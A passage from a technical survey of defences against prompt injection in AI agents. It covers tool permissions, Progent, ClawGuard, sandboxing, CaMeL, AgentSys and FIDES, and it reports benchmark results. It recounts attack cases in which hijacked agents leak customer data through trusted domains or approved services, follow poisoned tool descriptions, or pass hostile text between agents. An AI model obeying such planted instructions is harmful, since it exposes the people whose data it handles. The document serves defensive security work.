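For each of the agent's tools, the company next asks whether ordinary tickets require it, and then which of its inputs the model has to choose.

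| Current tool | After the change | Where the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up any customer | Look up the customer who opened this ticket | Database |
| Search all internal documents | Search only documents that the company would show a customer | Document store |
| Open any link | Removed | The tool no longer exists |
| Send a reply to any address | Send text to the address on file | Mail-sending code |
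| Any tool added later | Refused until someone writes a rule for it | Policy check |

The reply tool, for example, is narrowed so that the model supplies only the message text and the company's code takes the recipient from the customer's record. An attacker can write a ticket telling the model to send the reply elsewhere, but the tool has no recipient field. The code must also prevent the model from copying in other recipients or setting a different reply address.

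This protection disappears if the agent can change the address on file, as Meta's support assistant could in the Instagram attacks. The support company should therefore leave address changes to its website, where the customer has to prove their identity again.

A tool that moves money needs several limits. If the company added a refund tool, its code could allow one refund per order, only to the original payment method and never for more than the customer paid. A cap on each refund wouldn't be enough by itself, because a hijacked agent could make many small ones.

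If the policy check refuses every action that isn't on an allowed list, a new tool that someone forgets to add stays blocked until someone notices, which is inconvenient but safe. With a list of forbidden actions, the same oversight would let the agent use the tool. The policy check should also refuse calls when it can't reach the systems it depends on. The six agencies recommend listing approved versions of tools as well as their names, since an update can change what a tool does.

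### Progent and permissions for each task

The support agent does one job, so its developers can write its rules by hand. A general assistant may summarise emails in one session and book flights in the next, and no fixed set of rules suits both. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes having software generate permissions for each task.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. One rule might allow messages to a single colleague. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. The agent then receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can carry on with the user's task.

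In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules for the agent's tool calls from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. Progent applies a change automatically only if the new rules allow no tool call that the old ones didn't. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about formulas, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval. A hostile email may lead the model to propose looser rules, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

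Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate, the share of security tests in which the attacker reached their goal, from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. During these tests, the software approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

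Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and at most slightly fewer with some models. A current model would benefit less in absolute terms because it already resists more attacks. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was already only 6.8% without Progent, which reduced it to 0.5%.

These figures cover only attacks that need a forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the agent is permitted to book either one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Several attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded through policy errors, because the attacker's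 tools had names and descriptions so close to those of useful tools that the model allowed them.

### ClawGuard and the cost in completed tasks

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but divides the rules into two layers. The operator sets permanent rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. A model then derives task rules from the user's request, and the user confirms them before the agent calls any tool. The task rules can't override the permanent ones. ClawGuard allows calls that match an approved pattern, blocks those that match a forbidden one and asks the user about the rest.

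ClawGuard was tested with five models on six attack benchmarks, all in the open-source agent OpenClaw. The table gives results for three of the models on four of the benchmarks. Each cell shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first without ClawGuard and then with it.

| Benchmark | Where the hostile text was | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
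| AgentDojo | Content the agent read | 3.1% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| SkillInject | Instruction files installed in the agent | 60.7% → 13.1% | 29.8% → 6.0% | 1.2% → 0% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 66.4% → 16.4% | 35.6% → 12.8% | 9.6% → 0% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tool descriptions and responses | 68.9% → 12.9% | 0.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Even without ClawGuard, ordinary hostile content rarely fooled these models, at least in AgentDojo's attacks, which are old and public. Hostile text in tool descriptions and instruction files was far more dangerous because it looked like part of the agent's legitimate setup. A company that installs other people's tools therefore has more to gain from rules like ClawGuard's than the AgentDojo results suggest.

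The attacks that still succeeded show that a strictly enforced rule can be wrong. With weaker models, ClawGuard's inspections and task rules were less precise, and it sometimes treated a malicious action as part of the task. Other attacks in SkillInject needed no suspicious tool call, including one that made an agent give certain websites high scores without reviewing them.

Zhao and colleagues measured how the software affected agents' performance on ordinary web, operating-system and programming tasks. When it refused every call that needed approval, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on average. That rose to 95.1% when a user could approve up to three calls per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the original without approvals and 91.7% with them. Token use increased by about 5%.

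The attack rates come from tests where the software refused every approval request, so they correspond to the 87.4% figure. The 95.1% figure doesn't account for the possibility that a user who can approve calls might also approve an attacker's.

Both systems assume that the person giving the agent its task is honest, but the support agent's task comes from the ticket, which an attacker may have written. If a model derived the agent's permissions from that text, the attacker could influence them. The support company should therefore use fixed rules, which Progent supports and calls generic policies. On Agent Security Bench, hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero. They are practical here because the support agent has only a few tools.

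### Sandboxes and outbound proxies

Even with access to only one record per ticket, the support agent could leak many records over time. If an attacker plants hostile text in a document that the agent reads for 5% of its tickets, the text would reach the agent on 500 tickets a day, each from a different honest customer whose record the agent is supposed to have. Closing the outbound channels protects those customers.

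One way to limit an agent's access is to use a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. Anthropic sandboxes the code its agents run in three ways. The Claude website runs code in temporary containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses restrictions built into the user's operating system and blocks network access by default inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, which works on office files, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic has released its sandboxing software as open source (Willison, 2026), so other companies can use it for their own agents.

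Sandboxes matter most for agents that write and run code. A policy check can control whether an agent may run a program, but it can't easily predict everything the program will do. The support agent doesn't need to run code to answer tickets, so the company should leave that ability out.

The software around the support agent still needs some network access, which the company can control with an outbound proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The company blocks every other route out, including domain name lookups, because these can also carry data. The proxy allows connections only to approved destinations, which for the support agent are the model provider, the customer database, the document store and the mail service.

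Isolation makes an agent harder for the company's security staff to monitor. Anthropic's customers found that their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the barrier around the agent also blocked the software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Links and images in replies

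The company can send the agent's replies as plain text so that a customer's device doesn't load an image whose web address contains that customer's details, which a proxy on the company's network can't prevent. But many mail programs turn web addresses in plain text into links, so the code should also reject replies that contain web addresses written by the model. The model could instead choose from a fixed set of help pages, and the code would insert the link. For a parcel-tracking link, the code would take the web address from the order record.

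Building an agent's replies from plain text and approved links is safer than filtering out dangerous content, because a filter can miss some of it, as Microsoft's link filter did in EchoLeak. The drawbacks are that emails lose their formatting and the agent can't recommend a useful page that isn't on the approved list.

### An approved domain that expired

A list of approved destinations can fail even when the software enforces it correctly. In ForcedLeak, the 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, an image request could carry customer data to a domain on Salesforce's trusted list. The domain's registration had expired and someone else now controlled it, but it was still on the list.

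The researchers reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce introduced new restrictions on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain. It also restricted its agent services to sending output only to addresses on a trusted list, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. The repair was sensible, but the September 2026 case showed that it didn't end Salesforce's trouble with outbound links.

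The support company can avoid the 2025 mistake by recording, for each entry on its list, the person responsible, the reason it is there and a review date. For domains the company owns, the review should confirm that the registration is still current. Short lists are much easier to maintain, which is another reason to remove the agent's ability to open links.

### An approved service that accepted anyone's account

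In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack on it that required no human approval at any step. The attack entered through a document the user had uploaded and reached confidential files in a folder the user had connected, including loan documents with partial social security numbers.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked most outgoing traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. That service also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a hijacked agent running Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, uploaded a file to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of permitted destinations. In a separate test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sent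 out customer records the same way.

According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic later added a proxy inside the virtual machine that lets requests through to its service only if they carry the credential issued to that machine, so an upload to someone else's account now fails. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer.

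Anthropic now recommends thinking of each entry on a list of allowed addresses as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function available at that address. Anthropic also reports that the well-tested isolation software was dependable, while the proxy it built itself failed. This is a reason for a small company to use established software where it can.

The support company's list has the same potential gap, because its software must also reach the model provider. For that service, its proxy should accept only the company's own credential and allow only the functions the agent uses. The mail service needs similar limits, because a connection that can send one approved reply can probably send other messages too. The company should also assume an attacker knows what is on the list. Pluto Security found that in the April 2026 test version of Anthropic's Managed Agents,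 any program in the sandbox could read all the allowed destinations.

### Lockdown Mode and other provider settings

Some providers offer outbound restrictions as a setting. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The mode limits or turns off features that an attacker could use to send data out, whether or not anyone has recognised an attack. Web browsing, for instance, uses only stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT makes no live request that could carry private data, as *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk Labels Change ChatGPT Security* explains.

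A stored page can still contain hostile instructions, so Lockdown Mode doesn't stop an injection from distorting ChatGPT's answer. The mode is also optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents it as an advanced setting for higher-risk users. In June, OpenAI began extending it to eligible personal accounts, including free ones, and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*).

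Lockdown Mode suits a company whose employees use ChatGPT with confidential material and can do without live browsing. It is a ChatGPT setting, so it wouldn't protect a support agent that the company built on OpenAI's API, and the company would have to impose the restriction on that agent itself. If the agent needed information from other websites, the company could copy approved pages on a schedule and let the agent search the copies.

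### What a hijacked support agent could still do

After these changes, an attacker who controls the agent through a ticket can read only one customer record, normally their own. That record may still contain something they shouldn't see, such as a note that staff suspect them of fraud. The lookup tool should return only the fields that the agent needs and the customer is allowed to see. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can get that customer's record through the agent, but could probably get most of it from the website too.

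An attacker who plants text in a document could still get the agent to give honest customers false advice or tell them to call a fraudulent phone number. Rules about recipients and links would allow both. If the agent could also cancel orders, the planted text might make it cancel an order for the customer it is helping, even if a rule limited it to that customer's own orders. Rules based on where the data came from could block some of these actions, but they can't determine whether a reply is true.

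The six agencies would probably consider even this version too risky, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a customer's record is personal data. They also recommend human approval where an error would do serious harm, such as in outgoing network traffic. The support company can't have people approve 10,000 replies a day, but an error does less harm when each reply can go only to the customer whose record it contains.

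The agencies don't give a threshold for "low-risk", so the company has to decide for itself what qualifies. Their advice to expand an agent's access in stages is easier to follow. The company could start with tickets about delivery dates, where the lookup tool needs to return only an order's status, and add other fields once it has tested the restrictions.

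## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Even with narrow tools, planted text can make the support agent misuse the access it still has, because the same model reads the text and chooses the next tool call. A company can fix this by separating the two jobs, so that the component that chooses actions never reads text written by outsiders.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, whether it goes to a customer or another agent. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they look at what useful work a deliberately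 limited agent can do.

### Six design patterns

| Pattern | What the agent may do | What it gives up | A task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Turn a request into one of a fixed set of actions, without reading the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee | Giving customers a link to their last order |
| Plan-then-execute | Read results while carrying out a list of tool calls that it fixed beforehand | Changing course after a surprising result | Emailing today's calendar to a named colleague |
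| Map-reduce | Have a separate model call read each document and return a tightly limited answer | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Finding this month's invoices among many files |
| Dual model | Plan and call tools with one model, while another model without tools reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says | Summarising an email for the person who received it |
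| Code-then-execute | Write a complete program, then run it on untrusted data | Steps that the program didn't anticipate | Finding a document and sending it to someone |
| Context-minimisation | Delete the user's message from the prompt before writing the reply | Details of the message that would improve the reply | Quoting a car price from a database |

The action-selector pattern is the strictest, because no tool result reaches the model. Plan-then-execute is weaker, because hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a tool call to the plan but can change the body of the email that the plan sends. Some plans also contain tools that are dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose plan is limited to finding and moving files. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

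Map-reduce limits each hostile document's influence to its own result. In the invoice example, a separate model call answers yes or no for each file, so a malicious instruction can at most get its own file counted as an invoice. An attacker could do the same by submitting a fake invoice.

Context-minimisation helps when the attacker is the person talking to the agent, as in the support company's case. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to apply a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone. The message can still influence the query, so the software has to limit what a query can request.

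### Willison's two models

Willison (April 2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It divides an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between the two models.

If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the controller fetches the email, stores it as a variable and passes only the variable's name, not the email's text, to the privileged model. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize that variable. The controller then gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as another variable, and displays it to the user when the privileged model outputs an instruction to do so.

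Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. All other text from the quarantined model stays hidden behind variable names.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user, for instance into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

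Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found another flaw in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only the variable's name, so it will have the document sent to the attacker even though its plan was correct.

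The researchers responded with a system called CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted their criticism and called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

### How CaMeL carries out a task

Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

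1. The privileged model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the format of an email address.
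4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted. It does this with tags, a form of trust label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy check. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user to approve it.

Hostile text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the email was opened. The text can still change the address, but the policy check compares that address with a trusted list before the message is sent.

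The design may also improve privacy, because the company that supplies the privileged model never receives the contents of emails or files. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do the quarantined work.

CaMeL's guarantees depend on its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. The researchers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who get too many approval requests will start accepting all of them.

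### What CaMeL costs

Independent tests on AgentDojo support CaMeL's security but show that agents using it complete far fewer tasks. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *AGENTSYS* with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without a defence, attackers reached their goal in 30.66% of security tests, and the agent completed 63.54% of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks, and token use rose from 0.82 million to 6.09 million.

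*SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result, with no successful attacks in 629 tests and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase in token use with the larger GPT-4o, where the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A few tasks with very high token use would barely affect the median, which may explain part of the gap. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

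These comparisons come from teams testing their own rival defences, so they had less reason to get the best results from CaMeL. CaMeL also needs a model that can write a working program without seeing the data, and GPT-4o-mini is weak at programming by current standards.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include one of CaMeL's creators, tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The drop therefore seems to be smaller with better models, but it is still substantial.

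Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can make an extra tool call when a result is unexpected, whereas CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. In several tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used.

Some of the drawbacks are avoidable. A program has to handle results that its author has never seen, so each tool's description must specify the format of its output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to both benchmarks they used. A company that writes its own tools can add it once.

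The security benefit also depends on the model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 security tests per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had set no policies, so the improvement came only from separating the plan from the data. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tests against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's security. With a strong model, CaMeL's main benefit is protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, and a company has to weigh that against the tasks its agent would fail every day.

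### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database of job applicants contained hostile text. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. This happened even though CaMeL was protecting all three agents, because each one protected only its own plan.

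The researchers' solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and outside data, and software keeps the data out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against this version, but it lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. Similarly, if the support agent handed refund cases to a billing agent, it should pass the order number as a separate value and never paste the ticket into the billing agent's instructions.

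Google has used these ideas more loosely in its Chrome browser. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the browsing agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. But Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages, and Google describes that model as inherently vulnerable to indirect injection. This design keeps the agent flexible but relies on the critic's judgement instead of fixed rules like CaMeL's.

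### A fixed workflow for support tickets

Like Progent and ClawGuard, CaMeL trusts whoever makes the request, so the support company can't let a model write the program from a ticket. The company has to supply the program itself, which it can do by writing a workflow for each common kind of ticket.

1. The software takes the account number from the customer's sign-in and fetches a list of that customer's recent orders.
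2. A quarantined model reads the ticket and fills in a form with three fields: one of 12 ticket categories, the position of the relevant order in the list, and whether the customer wants to speak to a person.
3. Ordinary code checks that each value is one of the allowed options. If any value isn't, the ticket goes to staff.
4. The code runs the workflow for that category, such as looking up a delivery date.
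5. A separate model call writes the reply from the category, the order's details and approved help pages. It never receives the ticket.

This combines the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend for a customer service chatbot. No model chooses a tool call. The order details in the last step must leave out free text from outsiders, such as delivery notes.

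The form blocks instructions because its fields are too small to hold them. A choice among 12 categories contains less information than one letter of the alphabet. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this approach. Its quarantined model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The method also keeps any list of values short, so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

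In tests on three agents, the method stopped every attack. Without it, attacks succeeded in 31.7% of cases against a shopping agent, 63.0% against a calendar agent and 98.9% against an agent that fixed software bugs. The shopping and calendar agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the wording of a bug report often contains details that a form can't capture.

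Support tickets vary in the same way. "Where is my parcel?" fits the form well, but a long description of an intermittent fault does not. If 15% of tickets fitted no category, staff would receive 1,500 a day, which would take 125 hours at five minutes each. The company could reduce this by adding categories as it learned what customers ask about.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that developers have to design this kind of separation for each application, so a platform can't easily supply it ready-made. Hostile text can still make the quarantined model waste time and tokens, but limiting the length of its input and output would contain this waste.

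### False values in valid fields

The form restricts what information can pass from a ticket to the software, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true. Suppose the company adds a refund workflow, and a customer falsely writes that a parcel never arrived. The quarantined model correctly selects "missing parcel", and the workflow pays the customer, even though the ticket contained no injection. An injection could do similar damage by making the model choose the wrong category or order.

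Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of deception as separate from prompt injection, because the agent is still doing its assigned task, but they acknowledge it can cause harm. Their shopping agent limits that harm by having the quarantined model score each product review from 0 to 10 and then using the median score. One hostile review can't move the median far, though an attacker with many fake reviews could.

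The support company's own records are usually a better check than a median. For a missing parcel, the value from the ticket should determine only which workflow to start. The code should then check the courier's tracking data, the price paid and the customer's earlier claims before it approves a refund. Some claims, such as a report that a vase arrived broken, have no independent record. The company can send those to staff, or accept a small loss on cheap items.

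### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks require an agent to decide what to do from the content it finds, such as when a programmer asks a coding agent to follow the setup instructions in a project's documentation. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. They surveyed 41 defences and concluded from their designs that 34 can't support such tasks.

They also built a benchmark, AgentPI, to test agents that have to use what they read. Its 200 cases are spread evenly over five types of attack and four settings: banking, travel, office work and Slack. They ran eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. None was a dual-model design, but the results identify attacks that such designs also have to handle.

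Two of the defences, Progent and Melon, nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. Progent is the permission system that writes rules for each task. Melon runs the task again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still makes similar tool calls, since something other than the request must be causing them. Both also blocked nearly all attacks that planted instructions in a source the user had told the agent to follow.

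Neither did much against three less obvious attacks:

- hostile text supplied a false value, such as the wrong total for a dinner that the user wanted to split;
- it made a condition appear true, so that a transfer meant for accounts holding over $5,000 went ahead from one holding $100;
- it corrupted a comparison, such as which client had paid the most.

In each case, the agent called a tool that the user had authorised, so a check on the choice of tool found nothing wrong. CaMeL has a similar gap, because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note, untrusted data can steer a CaMeL program down any branch it already contains. In the transfer example, the program would be safe if it took the balance directly from the bank's numeric field, but might not be if it had a quarantined model read the whole statement.

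Defences can also stop an agent from completing most of these tasks. An agent using Progent completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks even without an attack. On AgentDojo, Progent had caused little or no drop in task completion, probably because AgentDojo's tasks rarely require an agent to follow directions in what it reads. The agent also ran faster with Progent than without it on AgentPI, but only because Progent refused so many tasks early. A company should therefore test a defence on its own tasks before trusting a benchmark's completion rate.

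At the support company, a customer might forward a courier's email and ask the agent to do whatever it says. The fixed workflow can't do that, so staff should handle such requests. If they are rare, excluding them from the workflow loses little. The same restriction would limit a general office assistant much more, because its users often want it to work out the next step from a message or document.

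### AgentSys

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to let an agent change its plan without reading raw outside text. In an ordinary agent, hostile text stays in the prompt, so attacks that arrive early tend to succeed more often. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first result, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third.

In AgentSys, the main agent must specify the information it needs before it calls a tool, for example a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output, returns only those fields, and is then discarded along with the raw output. The main agent then decides what to do next, so it can react to results in a way that a CaMeL program can't.

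A worker can call further tools if it needs more information. Before the worker makes a call with side effects, such as sending a message, another model checks whether the call fits the user's request. This validator receives the request and a record of earlier tool calls, but no tool output. If the validator rejects the call, AgentSys removes instruction-like text from the worker's input and lets the worker retry up to a fixed number of times.

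On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence. AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the undefended agent but roughly half as many as CaMeL. On Agent Security Bench, 4.25% of attacks against AgentSys succeeded.

Isolation prevented more attacks than the validator and the text removal did together. Without those two, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.19%, although the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks (56.10%). With both of them but no isolation, the attack success rate was 8.62%.

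AgentSys doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantee, because the worker can return free text. A field meant for a name can also contain an instruction, and the software checks only that the result is valid JSON. The validator doesn't review the main agent's own tool calls, so an instruction that reaches the main agent isn't checked again. When Wen and colleagues used an automated attacker that refined its attempts after each failure, the attack success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks, and a stronger attacker might do better.

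The support company could use a similar design for tickets that don't fit its form. The agent's tools would only be able to read that customer's record, and staff would approve the reply. The validator would have to compare each tool call with the company's description of what the agent may do, not with the ticket.

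## Labelling data by origin and checking where it may flow

CaMeL's interpreter checks an email address before sending anything to it because a tag shows that the address came from untrusted text. A company can attach such tags, or trust labels, to all the data its agent handles and have ordinary code check them before each tool call. This approach, called information-flow control, lets the agent read widely but restricts what it can then do with the data.

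Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical basis in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her lattice is a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are. For any two labels, there is a least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both, so software can always work out the label for combined data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes several recent defences as extensions of this work.

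### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Each item carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered the item. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When software combines items, it applies this rule:

- the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted;
- the result's permitted readers are the people who may read every input.

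Suppose customer A files a ticket and the support agent, because of an injection or a bug, fetches customer B's record.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| A's ticket | Untrusted | A, staff |
| B's record | Trusted | B, staff |
| Reply that the model writes after reading both | Untrusted | Staff |

In set notation, {A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}. The reply would go to A, who isn't in that set, so the code blocks it. Nothing in the ticket can change this, because the code compares labels without interpreting the text.

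The rule cautiously treats everything the model read as having influenced what it wrote, since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model used. The code would therefore block the reply even if the reply contained nothing from B's record.

Labels also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to have them yet. After reading both, the agent can write only to people allowed to read both emails, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. It could have replied to him if Priya had copied him into her email.

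Once the support agent's credential gives access to only one customer record per ticket, this check should rarely block anything. It still helps if the lookup tool has a bug, and it also covers data outside the customer database, such as case notes and stored memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels on top of least privilege, so a company should restrict the credential first.

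### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. It labels messages, tool results and the inputs to tool calls, and enforces two main policies:

- a tool call with serious consequences can run only if nothing untrusted influenced it;
- data can go out through a channel only if everyone who receives it there may read it.

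The second policy doesn't stop hostile text from triggering a tool call, but it limits what the call can leak.

Under the first policy, an ordinary agent would soon be unable to take any consequential action, because every tool result joins the conversation and a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as Willison's dual-model pattern does, but it hides only the values that would make the conversation's label stricter. For example, the model might still read an email's timestamp while the subject and body stay hidden.

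If a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, FIDES works as follows:

1. The model calls the email tool, and FIDES puts the untrusted text into variables.
2. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise those variables. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the summary's variable.
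4. FIDES checks the labels. The choice of tool and the recipient came from the user's request, so they are trusted. The policy can accept an untrusted message body and still require a trusted recipient.

Sometimes the model needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can then return yes or no, and the label records that the answer has only two possible values. A policy may let such an answer influence an action because, like the fields in the support company's form, it is too small to hold an instruction.

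### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't flow directly into a channel whose readers aren't entitled to it. The guarantee depends on correct labels and doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent opened one public web page for customers in debt and a different page for everyone else, anyone able to watch those requests could learn who was in debt, even though the agent sent no private text.

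*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest in systems where data can easily become instructions, because an attacker can then leak information efficiently through the agent's choices. Closing this gap completely would mean banning almost every public action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

The table shows results for FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It excludes attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful. The completion rates were measured without attacks and averaged over the benchmark's four settings.

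| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful, and hiding text in variables recovered some of that usefulness. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. The drop from 84% to 50% matters more to a company deciding whether to adopt it. A better model narrows the gap, since FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, such as refusing to make a payment after reading instructions in an untrusted file.

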